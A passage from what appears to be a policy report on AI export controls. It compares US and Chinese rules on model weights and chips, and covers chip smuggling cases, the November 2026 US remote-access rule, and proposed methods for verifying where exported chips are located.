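China may soon have broader rules than the United States. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas but not to giving foreigners access to one through a website, app or programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

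Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The licensing may give Beijing some say over future releases, depending on how officials apply it. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

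| | US rule of January 2025 | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Exporting the most advanced closed weights | Any foreigner's access to two models | Exporting 23 kinds of AI technology |
| Open weights | Exempt | Not at issue, because both models were closed | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports |
| Use of a model over a network | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
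| Status in December 2026 | Removed without being enforced | Lifted after 18 days | Draft, with registration in the meantime |

### Open release

Publication is probably the largest of the three routes, because it is legal and anyone can download the file. Open models trail closed ones by only about four months, so even keeping every closed model within a border would do little more than delay outsiders, unless it also slowed the developers of open models.

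*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that open models are quickly gaining users in the United States and elsewhere. Users do not need their own chips, because a cloud company in any country with enough chips can run a published model for them.

A government that wants to keep weights from foreigners has to act before publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

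### Theft

There is little public evidence about the theft of weights. The best-known leak was of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Meta gave the weights to selected researchers, and within about a week one person with legitimate access had posted them online for everyone.

Two incidents reported in late 2026 show that leading developers have weak points, although neither involved weights. Researchers at the security company Cathedral said their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under twelve hours. eSecurity Planet (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, said it exposed no model weights, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. In October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer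 has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee arrested...* that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a company that does notice may choose not to disclose the theft. Market sales eventually exposed the hidden southern bluefin catch, but stolen weights may never appear on a market, especially if a government uses them privately.

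Export licences do little to prevent theft because they only restrain people who follow the law. Security standards could help more. The 2025 rule would have imposed some on foreign companies that received US weights, but its licensing rules did not protect weights that stayed in the United States.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The stronger model's weights stay where they are, so a rule about exporting weights does not apply. The copy is usually imperfect, but the developer saves much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers.

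Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which could pass for the activity of a busy customer. A company has to find the connections between accounts to detect this kind of coordinated use.

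On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, 2026). Chinese officials had already answered such complaints in talks in July, where they reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*).

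It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is impartial, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped, because a few well-chosen answers may teach a model more than millions of routine ones. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the disputed answers, and only the developers have the data to do that.

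If the US official is right, restricting access to closed models might also slow Chinese open models and widen the four-month gap. This is the best argument for controlling access rather than weights. But the June order shows how damaging such a control can be if the company cannot tell which customers are foreign, let alone which of them are distilling.

### Should governments license weights?

The security argument for licensing is strongest for models that could do serious harm and have no open equivalent yet. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules are not equipped to deal with the risks once a developer has released the weights. A licence would let officials test a model before release. Even a few months' delay could help if software companies use the time to fix flaws that the model can find. Licences could also limit how many companies hold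 a copy, which would lower the risk of a leak.

In the United States, licensing also raises a free speech question. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment but says any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the amendment protects source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another. Weights are a weaker case, because nobody writes them line by line and hardly anyone can read them. But researchers publish and study them much as they do other scientific results.

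Since a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has required officials who license speech to decide quickly and to allow a prompt court ruling. Under a licensing system with these protections, officials could still stop a dangerous release, but they would have to give their reasons and defend them before a judge. The June order took effect immediately, before any court had considered it.

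Licensing open models would do much more harm than licensing closed ones. Just Security, a US law and policy site, argues that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. Export controls would also do little about domestic misuse. Most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to afford to build a leading model. Many will instead adapt open ones to local languages and laws, according to another Just Security article. Restricting open models could also weaken security. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread.

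Governments have options between banning open models and leaving them unregulated. Tech Policy Press, which publishes commentary on technology and democracy, calls a ban a terrible idea but says developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel favour technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation across society. These approaches seem more sensible than licensing every release, but they are weakest against the rare model that is too dangerous to publish at all. A narrow licensing requirement, with testing and a right of appeal, would be justified for such models.

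### Releases by outsiders

Even a well-designed US export licence would not apply to a Chinese company that trains a model in China and publishes it. The Atlantic tuna commission had the same problem in the 1990s with longliners flagged to Belize and Honduras, which were not members and so were not bound by its rules.

Restraint by one side can also help the other, as it does in a fishery. Just Security predicts that if the United States stops publishing open models, users around the world will turn to Chinese ones, and China's progress is unlikely to slow. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, has published a related argument that the United States cannot stay ahead by reserving its best models for itself. These predictions are plausible for ordinary commercial models, where users can easily switch, but less convincing for a model with a dangerous ability that no foreign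 developer has matched, because users have no equivalent to switch to.

The Atlantic commission's members eventually pressured outsiders by refusing to buy their fish. Some US officials have suggested a similar approach to Chinese open models, using export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for the alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

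A refusal to buy would hurt developers of open models much less than it hurt the longliners. A published model is free to download and does not pass through customs. The United States could press American cloud companies and websites not to host Chinese models. That would make the models less convenient for American businesses, and the developers might lose some paying customers. People elsewhere could still download the models from other sites, and anyone who had a copy could keep using it.

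China's government has the most direct power over these releases. If its final export list keeps even a simple licensing step for new open-source models, Chinese officials could hold back a model they considered too dangerous. They have no obvious reason to do so just to preserve an American lead, but they might if the model threatened China as well.

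## How do buyers get round controls on chips and rented compute?

Chinese companies that cannot legally import the most advanced US chips have still gained access to them in two ways. Some have bought chips through companies in third countries that smuggled them into China, which breaks US law. Others have rented chips in data centres outside China, which US export rules generally allowed until November 2026. A new rule requires licences for the larger rentals and takes into account who owns the customer, but the US government has few officials abroad to check compliance.

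### US chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The original rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, then made versions for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year after the original rule, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the data exchange test. The stated aim was to restrict China's access to technology that could modernise its military.

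Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is somewhere else, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

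The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced, would have restricted closed model weights and rationed chips across most of the world. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) compares it to the Allied powers' rationing in the First World War. Most countries would each have been allowed roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, while large US cloud companies and close allies could have had far more. No government has come closer to dividing the world's compute into national shares, the way tuna commissions divide a catch.

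Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, officials now decide case by case whether to allow exports of some fairly advanced chips to China. They still refuse by default when the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. A subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore have a worse chance of getting the same chip than its parent in Shenzhen, probably because officials worried about losing track of chips in third countries.

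### Diversion through third countries

In a typical diversion case, a company in a country with looser controls orders servers and says it will use them itself. It then sends them to China or sells them to someone who does. The first buyer may be a front with no real business, like the shell companies that hold fishing vessels for hidden owners.

By 2024 there was good evidence that restricted chips were reaching China. Sophia's *US asks Nvidia to investigate how its chips ended up in China* cites a Reuters review of tender documents showing that several Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained the chips through resellers. Nvidia said that it insists customers follow the export rules, and that grey-market resales burden its business.

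Sales figures are a poor guide to where chips end up, because the country that pays for a chip may not be the one that receives it. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18 percent of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue. Most of the difference is innocent, because multinational companies often pay from one office and take delivery elsewhere.

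#### How many chips have buyers smuggled?

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The report estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A serious competitor would be able to train leading models with 140,000 chips, while 10,000 would matter much less.

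The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports about individual deals, and nobody knows how many deals reporters missed. Investigators of southern bluefin tuna could use auction statistics, but smuggled chips go to private data centres, and no public market records their arrival.

The Financial Times used a narrower method in July 2025, counting only the deals it could find through sales contracts, company filings and interviews. It concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that would be about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year if the trade continued at the same rate. The two estimates cover different years and are roughly consistent, but they are not fully independent because both rely on journalists' sources.

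#### Prosecutions

Court cases give more reliable details about individual schemes, although an indictment contains only the prosecutors' side.

| Case | What prosecutors described | Result when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Three men deceived server suppliers about who would receive the goods, in deals worth about $390 million | Fraud charges |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people used a front company with a property firm's name to send 400 older Nvidia chips to China through other countries | Charges |
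| Texas, December 2025 | A company and its owner exported or tried to export at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips | Guilty pleas |
| New York, March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, diverted servers to China through a Southeast Asian company | Charges against the three but not Super Micro |

The New York case is by far the largest. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also allege that the defendants used dummy servers to mislead inspectors. If so, inspectors can't confirm that the chips are in a data centre just by counting the machines.

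At about $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $510 million would buy nearly 13,000 chips. One scheme could therefore have moved more chips in weeks than the low estimate for all of 2024, so a total that low is hard to believe for 2025. The guilty pleas in Texas involve a much smaller sum, and the other cases in the table began as unproven accusations.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries elsewhere in Southeast Asia (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). At $40,000 a chip, that would be almost 190,000 chips, more than the median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion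 in deals and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. It has also hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says the reports' claims are "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

US officials have confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed, but not that anybody broke the law. According to the official account in Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, the Commerce and Justice departments identified "suspicious activity" in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Officials later inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang, and the Justice Department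 then took charge of a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own investigation into possible false declarations connected with server purchases. Its government has stressed that its investigation of Alice Huang is not about espionage. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's office wrote to the Commerce Department, asking it to look into Megaspeed's ownership and ties to US chip companies.

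The most concrete public evidence comes from Indonesia, where officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without their processors, which suggests the chips were never installed there but doesn't show where they went. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was checking with customs whether chips had been re-exported from Malaysia and, if so, whether this was legal.

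Whether anyone broke the law depends on facts the authorities have not made public. If someone shipped the chips to China without a licence, that was smuggling. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers rented them, the arrangement was probably legal at the time. And if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was a Chinese company, exporters would have needed a licence to sell it the chips, wherever they ended up.

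Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. The investigation drew public attention just before the Commerce Department issued its new rule.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. This was generally legal because the US Commerce Department's 2009 and 2014 opinions on remote use also covered rented computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. Both opinions came before renting chips to train large AI models became a major business.

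Renting chips abroad was safer for the Chinese customer than smuggling them. The customer did not have to hide anything, the manufacturer still supported the chips, and the data centre's owner could borrow money against a legal contract. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

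Host countries had reason to welcome the business because data centres bring investment and rent, while the United States believes the resulting security risk falls mainly on itself. Countries with open vessel registries are in a similar position, but data centres bring in far more money, so their hosts have more to lose from strict controls.

### The November 2026 rule

The bureau released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule covers ordinary AI chips, but its text uses "super intelligence" wherever others would say "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order that changed the government's vocabulary.

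#### Licences for data centres

The part on rentals applies anywhere in the world. In outline, it works like this:

1. A supplier of advanced chips finds out who will use the data centre they are going to. The supplier has to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China, Macau and the other listed countries.
2. The supplier works out whether the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries. Data centres that share work over a network as one system count together.
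3. If it will, and the supplier knows this, the supplier needs a licence. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials decide each application case by case.
4. If a data centre takes on such customers only after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.
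5. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but the same chips can train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer is running.

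The rule controls shipments and transfers of chips according to how a data centre will use them, but it does not define renting as an export. A data centre that already has its chips mainly risks being unable to buy more. Pacific island states used similar leverage when they attached high-seas conditions to their tuna licences.

#### How many chips is 12,000,000 units?

A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard server version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

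*989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758*

| Nvidia chip | Rating | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H20, a weaker chip made for China | 2,368 | about 5,070 |
| A100, from 2020 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| B200, a Blackwell chip | about 36,000 | about 330 |

About 760 H100s would fill 95 standard servers and cost around $30 million including supporting equipment, which is small for a data centre. The arrangement reported in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold if its chips had the B200's rating.

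A company renting 758 chips, just below the threshold, could still do useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same rating as the H100. That is roughly two months on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, or about five months on 758. The company could therefore match an efficient model from 2024, but it would fall well behind developers with tens of thousands of newer chips. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, not to everything a customer rents worldwide.

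#### Licences for five countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The bureau says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the government receives the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. A US cloud company can therefore still bring chips to its data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would need the other kind if it rented more than 12 million units of computing power there to Chinese companies.

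The rule also requires factories to treat certain advanced chips as controlled unless they can show otherwise, and it gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a country that needs licences. Without this change, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might have designed its own and had a factory in a third country make them.

The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says it may restrict imports from them, add licence requirements or lower their status in the export control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies and people involved in evasion, cutting them off from US technology.

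### How the rule compares with the fisheries record

The parent-company test addresses the weakness that fishing vessel owners exploited with flags of convenience. The US rule still applies to a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore or moves its contract from Malaysia to another country.

An ownership test depends on accurate information about who owns and controls a company. A cloud company with a Singaporean owner on paper might act for a Chinese customer, much like the front companies that own trawlers in Ghana, and a data centre operator who sees only a contract and a payment could miss the connection. The rule requires companies to look for indirect control, which is more than most tuna commissions require, but the records they check may still be inaccurate.

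The threatened penalties on countries resemble the import bans that the Atlantic tuna commission imposed on flag states in the 1990s. Both target countries because they can control the businesses on their territory or register. The bans worked best once vessel owners had no good alternative market. The United States has similar leverage as long as data centres have no good alternative to US-designed chips, but countries under pressure could turn to Chinese chips if those improve enough.

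Smugglers may also reroute shipments through a sixth country, much as vessel owners switched to flags that nobody had sanctioned yet. The secretary can add countries to the list, but this only partly solves the problem because officials must first notice the new route.

But the United States wrote this rule for its own security, without a commission, and the five countries had no vote and no right to object and opt out. The advantage is that no other country could veto or weaken the rule. The United States can also relax its controls alone, as the Bureau of Industry and Security says it did for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Countries with less influence may conclude that the outcome depends as much on their relations with the United States as on how well they control diversion.

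The American rule is closer to the European Union's yellow and red cards than to the commission's bans. Like the United States, the EU acts alone, and it spares its own members just as the American rule exempts US-headquartered companies from the five-country licences. The exemption may be justified, because US officials can more easily punish a company at home. But it gives American cloud companies an advantage over their Malaysian or Brazilian competitors.

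Chip controls also serve a different purpose from a tuna commission's rules. A fishing state benefits directly from a larger stock, but Malaysia gains nothing so direct from slowing down Chinese AI, and it may lose customers. Its main reason to comply is therefore fear of losing access to chips, whereas members of a tuna commission comply, at least some of the time, because they share an interest in the fish.

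### Objections from the five countries and industry

The governments concerned have been cautious in public. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. It is discussing the details with US officials and the effects with local companies. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking its data centre industry about the likely impact.

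Thailand came close to accepting the rule. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was "prepared", did not want to be a hub for passing US goods to China, and would examine data centres more closely.

Brazil's government is assessing the impact of US restrictions on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, reports that the US licence requirement could affect the government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres that a national incentive programme is meant to attract. Queiroz points out that the rule, though not a general embargo, lets the US government approve or refuse Brazilian projects by its own security criteria. A country could reasonably object to that power even if the US never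 refuses its projects.

Companies have complained more about legal risk. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers were legal. If the bureau now regards some of those projects as violations, operators who relied on its earlier opinions could face legal action.

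The bureau also skipped the usual consultation by issuing an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. It cited its powers under a 2018 export control law. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. There was a case for speed, because a long consultation would have given customers time to sign contracts and smugglers time to move chips. But officials had known about renting for years, and 90 days is not long for a data centre to trace the owners of its customers, apply for a licence and get an answer. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the US data centre company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim.

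### Who will check?

As of 2025, the bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five newly listed countries. One officer can visit only a small fraction of those countries' data centres, and a visit may not reveal much if the operator has prepared for it or if one company owns the chips and another uses them.

Licensing also needs staff. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export licence applications were stuck at the bureau, its worst backlog in more than 30 years. The new rule adds applications from five countries and from data centres everywhere, and officials will have to decide each data centre case individually. If they are slow, honest operators will lose business, but smugglers will be unaffected because they do not apply for licences.

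The rule therefore leaves much of the checking to exporters and data centres, which earn money when a sale goes ahead. Malta's government had a similar conflict of interest when it validated documents for its own tuna farms. The threat of prosecution gives companies a reason to be careful, especially large ones that depend on US technology. It does less to deter a front company that can close and reopen under another name.

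Local authorities could do more than a few American officers because they can enter buildings, examine customs records and question directors, as the Indonesian raid and the Singaporean investigation show. Lying to a supplier or a customs officer may also be a crime under local law, which they can enforce whatever they think of US policy on China. Their help will probably depend on whether the United States shares what it knows and decides quickly on licences for law-abiding buyers.

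## Could chips and models carry documents as fish do?

Advanced chips could carry something like a catch document. Each chip has a serial number, and recent designs also have a unique secret key. A handful of companies design these chips, and owners return to those companies for software, repairs and newer chips. Documents would work much less well for model weights, because anyone with the file can copy it without going through a seller, a port or customs, and can then try to remove any identifying marks.

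Lawmakers and researchers have proposed five kinds of record.

| Record | What it would contain | Who would vouch for it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Serial number, owner, location and every transfer | Manufacturer first, then each seller | Proposed; US officials have export filings but no current inventory |
| Location check | Time a chip takes to answer a known server | Whoever runs the server | Prototype and optional Nvidia software; bill before Congress |
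| Customer check | Identity, owners and stated purpose of whoever rents chips | Cloud company | Partly required by the US rule of November 2026 |
| Training declaration | Developer, amount of computation, energy used | Developer | Required in the European Union for the largest models |
| Model fingerprint | A mark or pattern that links weights to their developer | Developer or an outside tester | Research |

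### A register of chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested that governments could require producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer of an AI chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add the chip's declared use and have outside auditors visit large data centres.

The first entry in a chip's document would be the most reliable, because leading-edge factories are so hard to build that nobody could easily make unregistered "ghost chips". In a farmed bluefin's document, the first figure depends on somebody counting live fish in a net. Chips also do not grow or lose weight in processing, so officials would not need conversion factors.

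Later entries in the register would be less reliable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a few large distributors supply a scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips, although the law does not let them ignore warning signs. Each resale could introduce an error into the register, like the unrecorded first buyer in the bluefin system.

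US officials already learn the quantities and end users of chip exports from licence applications and export filings. These records show what companies have shipped, but not what is in a particular building today. Only data centres in a special pre-approval programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Inspectors could check a register by visiting and reading serial numbers. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Since a sticker is no better than a paper form, inspectors would do better to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with its secret key.

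Officials could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Suppose a company has moved 200 of its 2,000 chips to China, and officials ask for 20. The chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is:

*1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88*

If only 20 of the 2,000 are missing, the chance of detection falls to 18 percent, so this method works much better against large diversions than small ones. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be light, because data centres already replace about 0.45 percent of such chips a year when they fail. For a fleet of 2,000, however, a request for 20 would equal about two years of ordinary replacements, which is not a trivial burden. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the burden would be negligible, and a sample of 20 would be just as likely to detect a diversion if the same share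 of chips were missing.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

A chip that is switched on and connected can help to show where it is. A landmark server, at a known place, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

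*greatest possible distance = (reply time ÷ 2) × 200 km*

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in China. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds might be in China, or in Malaysia on a slow connection, so the test can rule out China but cannot prove that a chip is there.

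Locating a chip by how quickly it replies to a server works less well near borders. A chip that replies to a server in Hanoi after 2 milliseconds could be anywhere within 200 kilometres, an area that includes part of southern China. More servers would narrow the area, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that internet providers could supply maps of their networks as a further check.

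An owner who wants to cheat can send traffic by a roundabout route, but the chip then fails to prove that it is where it should be. Private high-speed lines are a bigger problem if the server assumes ordinary internet speeds. A stricter test would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would put a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds within 1,500 kilometres whatever line it uses. The most serious attacks would be to extract a chip's key or take over the landmark server. The method also cannot locate chips in a crate or warehouse, where smugglers are likely to divert them, so the diversion would go unnoticed until the chips fail to report from their destination.

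*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) stated that nobody could know a chip's location or owner after export. Since then, researchers have built a rudimentary version of the timing test for Nvidia's H100. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country they are in. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Its use is optional, so a smuggler would not use it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

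#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make checks on exported chips compulsory. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a statement from the office of its sponsor, Bill Huizenga. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version would include it, according to a July news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act was not yet law.

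*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June to the House's defence bill, would give the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips made for data centres. The secretary could choose among regular audits or inventories, statements from a US-based or otherwise trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, checks that estimate a chip's location from its reply time, and other methods that give "significant confidence". The secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a register.

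The choice of method matters because a company that vouches for its own chips is in the same position as a flag state that validates its own fleet's catch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a data centre could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post "not deeply researched", but the alleged dummy servers make the worry reasonable. The secretary could still order surprise visits.

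The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs the bill and has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Its own software suggests that a cooperative customer's chips can be located, but nobody has publicly shown that the method works against an owner determined to defeat it.

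### Do the chips in a country add up?

Officials could run a mass-balance check on a whole country without waiting for new technology. They would compare the chips sold to it with the number its known data centres can power:

*unexplained chips = chips delivered − (power available for AI ÷ power per chip)*

Suppose sellers have delivered 100,000 H100s to a country over the past year, and its known data centres have 60 megawatts available for AI. An H100 with its share of the server, network and cooling needs about 1.5 kilowatts. The data centres can therefore run 40,000 chips, which leaves 60,000 unaccounted for.

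Some of that gap may be harmless. If the data centres are efficient enough to need only 1.3 kilowatts per chip, they could run about 46,000 chips. If buyers have not yet installed the last three months' deliveries, another 25,000 may be in storage. Even under these generous assumptions, about 29,000 chips would remain unexplained.

Even then, officials would not have proved smuggling. The chips might be in a data centre that officials do not know about, or the buyer might have re-exported them legally. The sales records might show where the customer paid rather than where the chips went, as with Nvidia's sales to Singapore. A large gap is still a good reason to demand serial numbers and visit the buyers.

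Finding no gap would prove even less. If the same country had power for 120,000 chips, smugglers could remove all 100,000 and the calculation would still show no gap. Spare electrical capacity could hide missing chips, much as a generous growth allowance hides illegal fish on a tuna farm. Meter readings would be a better test than capacity, since a data centre full of dummy servers uses very little power, but operators would have to share the readings.

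The check is more useful for a single building. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector who knows only roughly how many chips a company bought can still tell if the company's building could not house them.

### Who is renting the chips?

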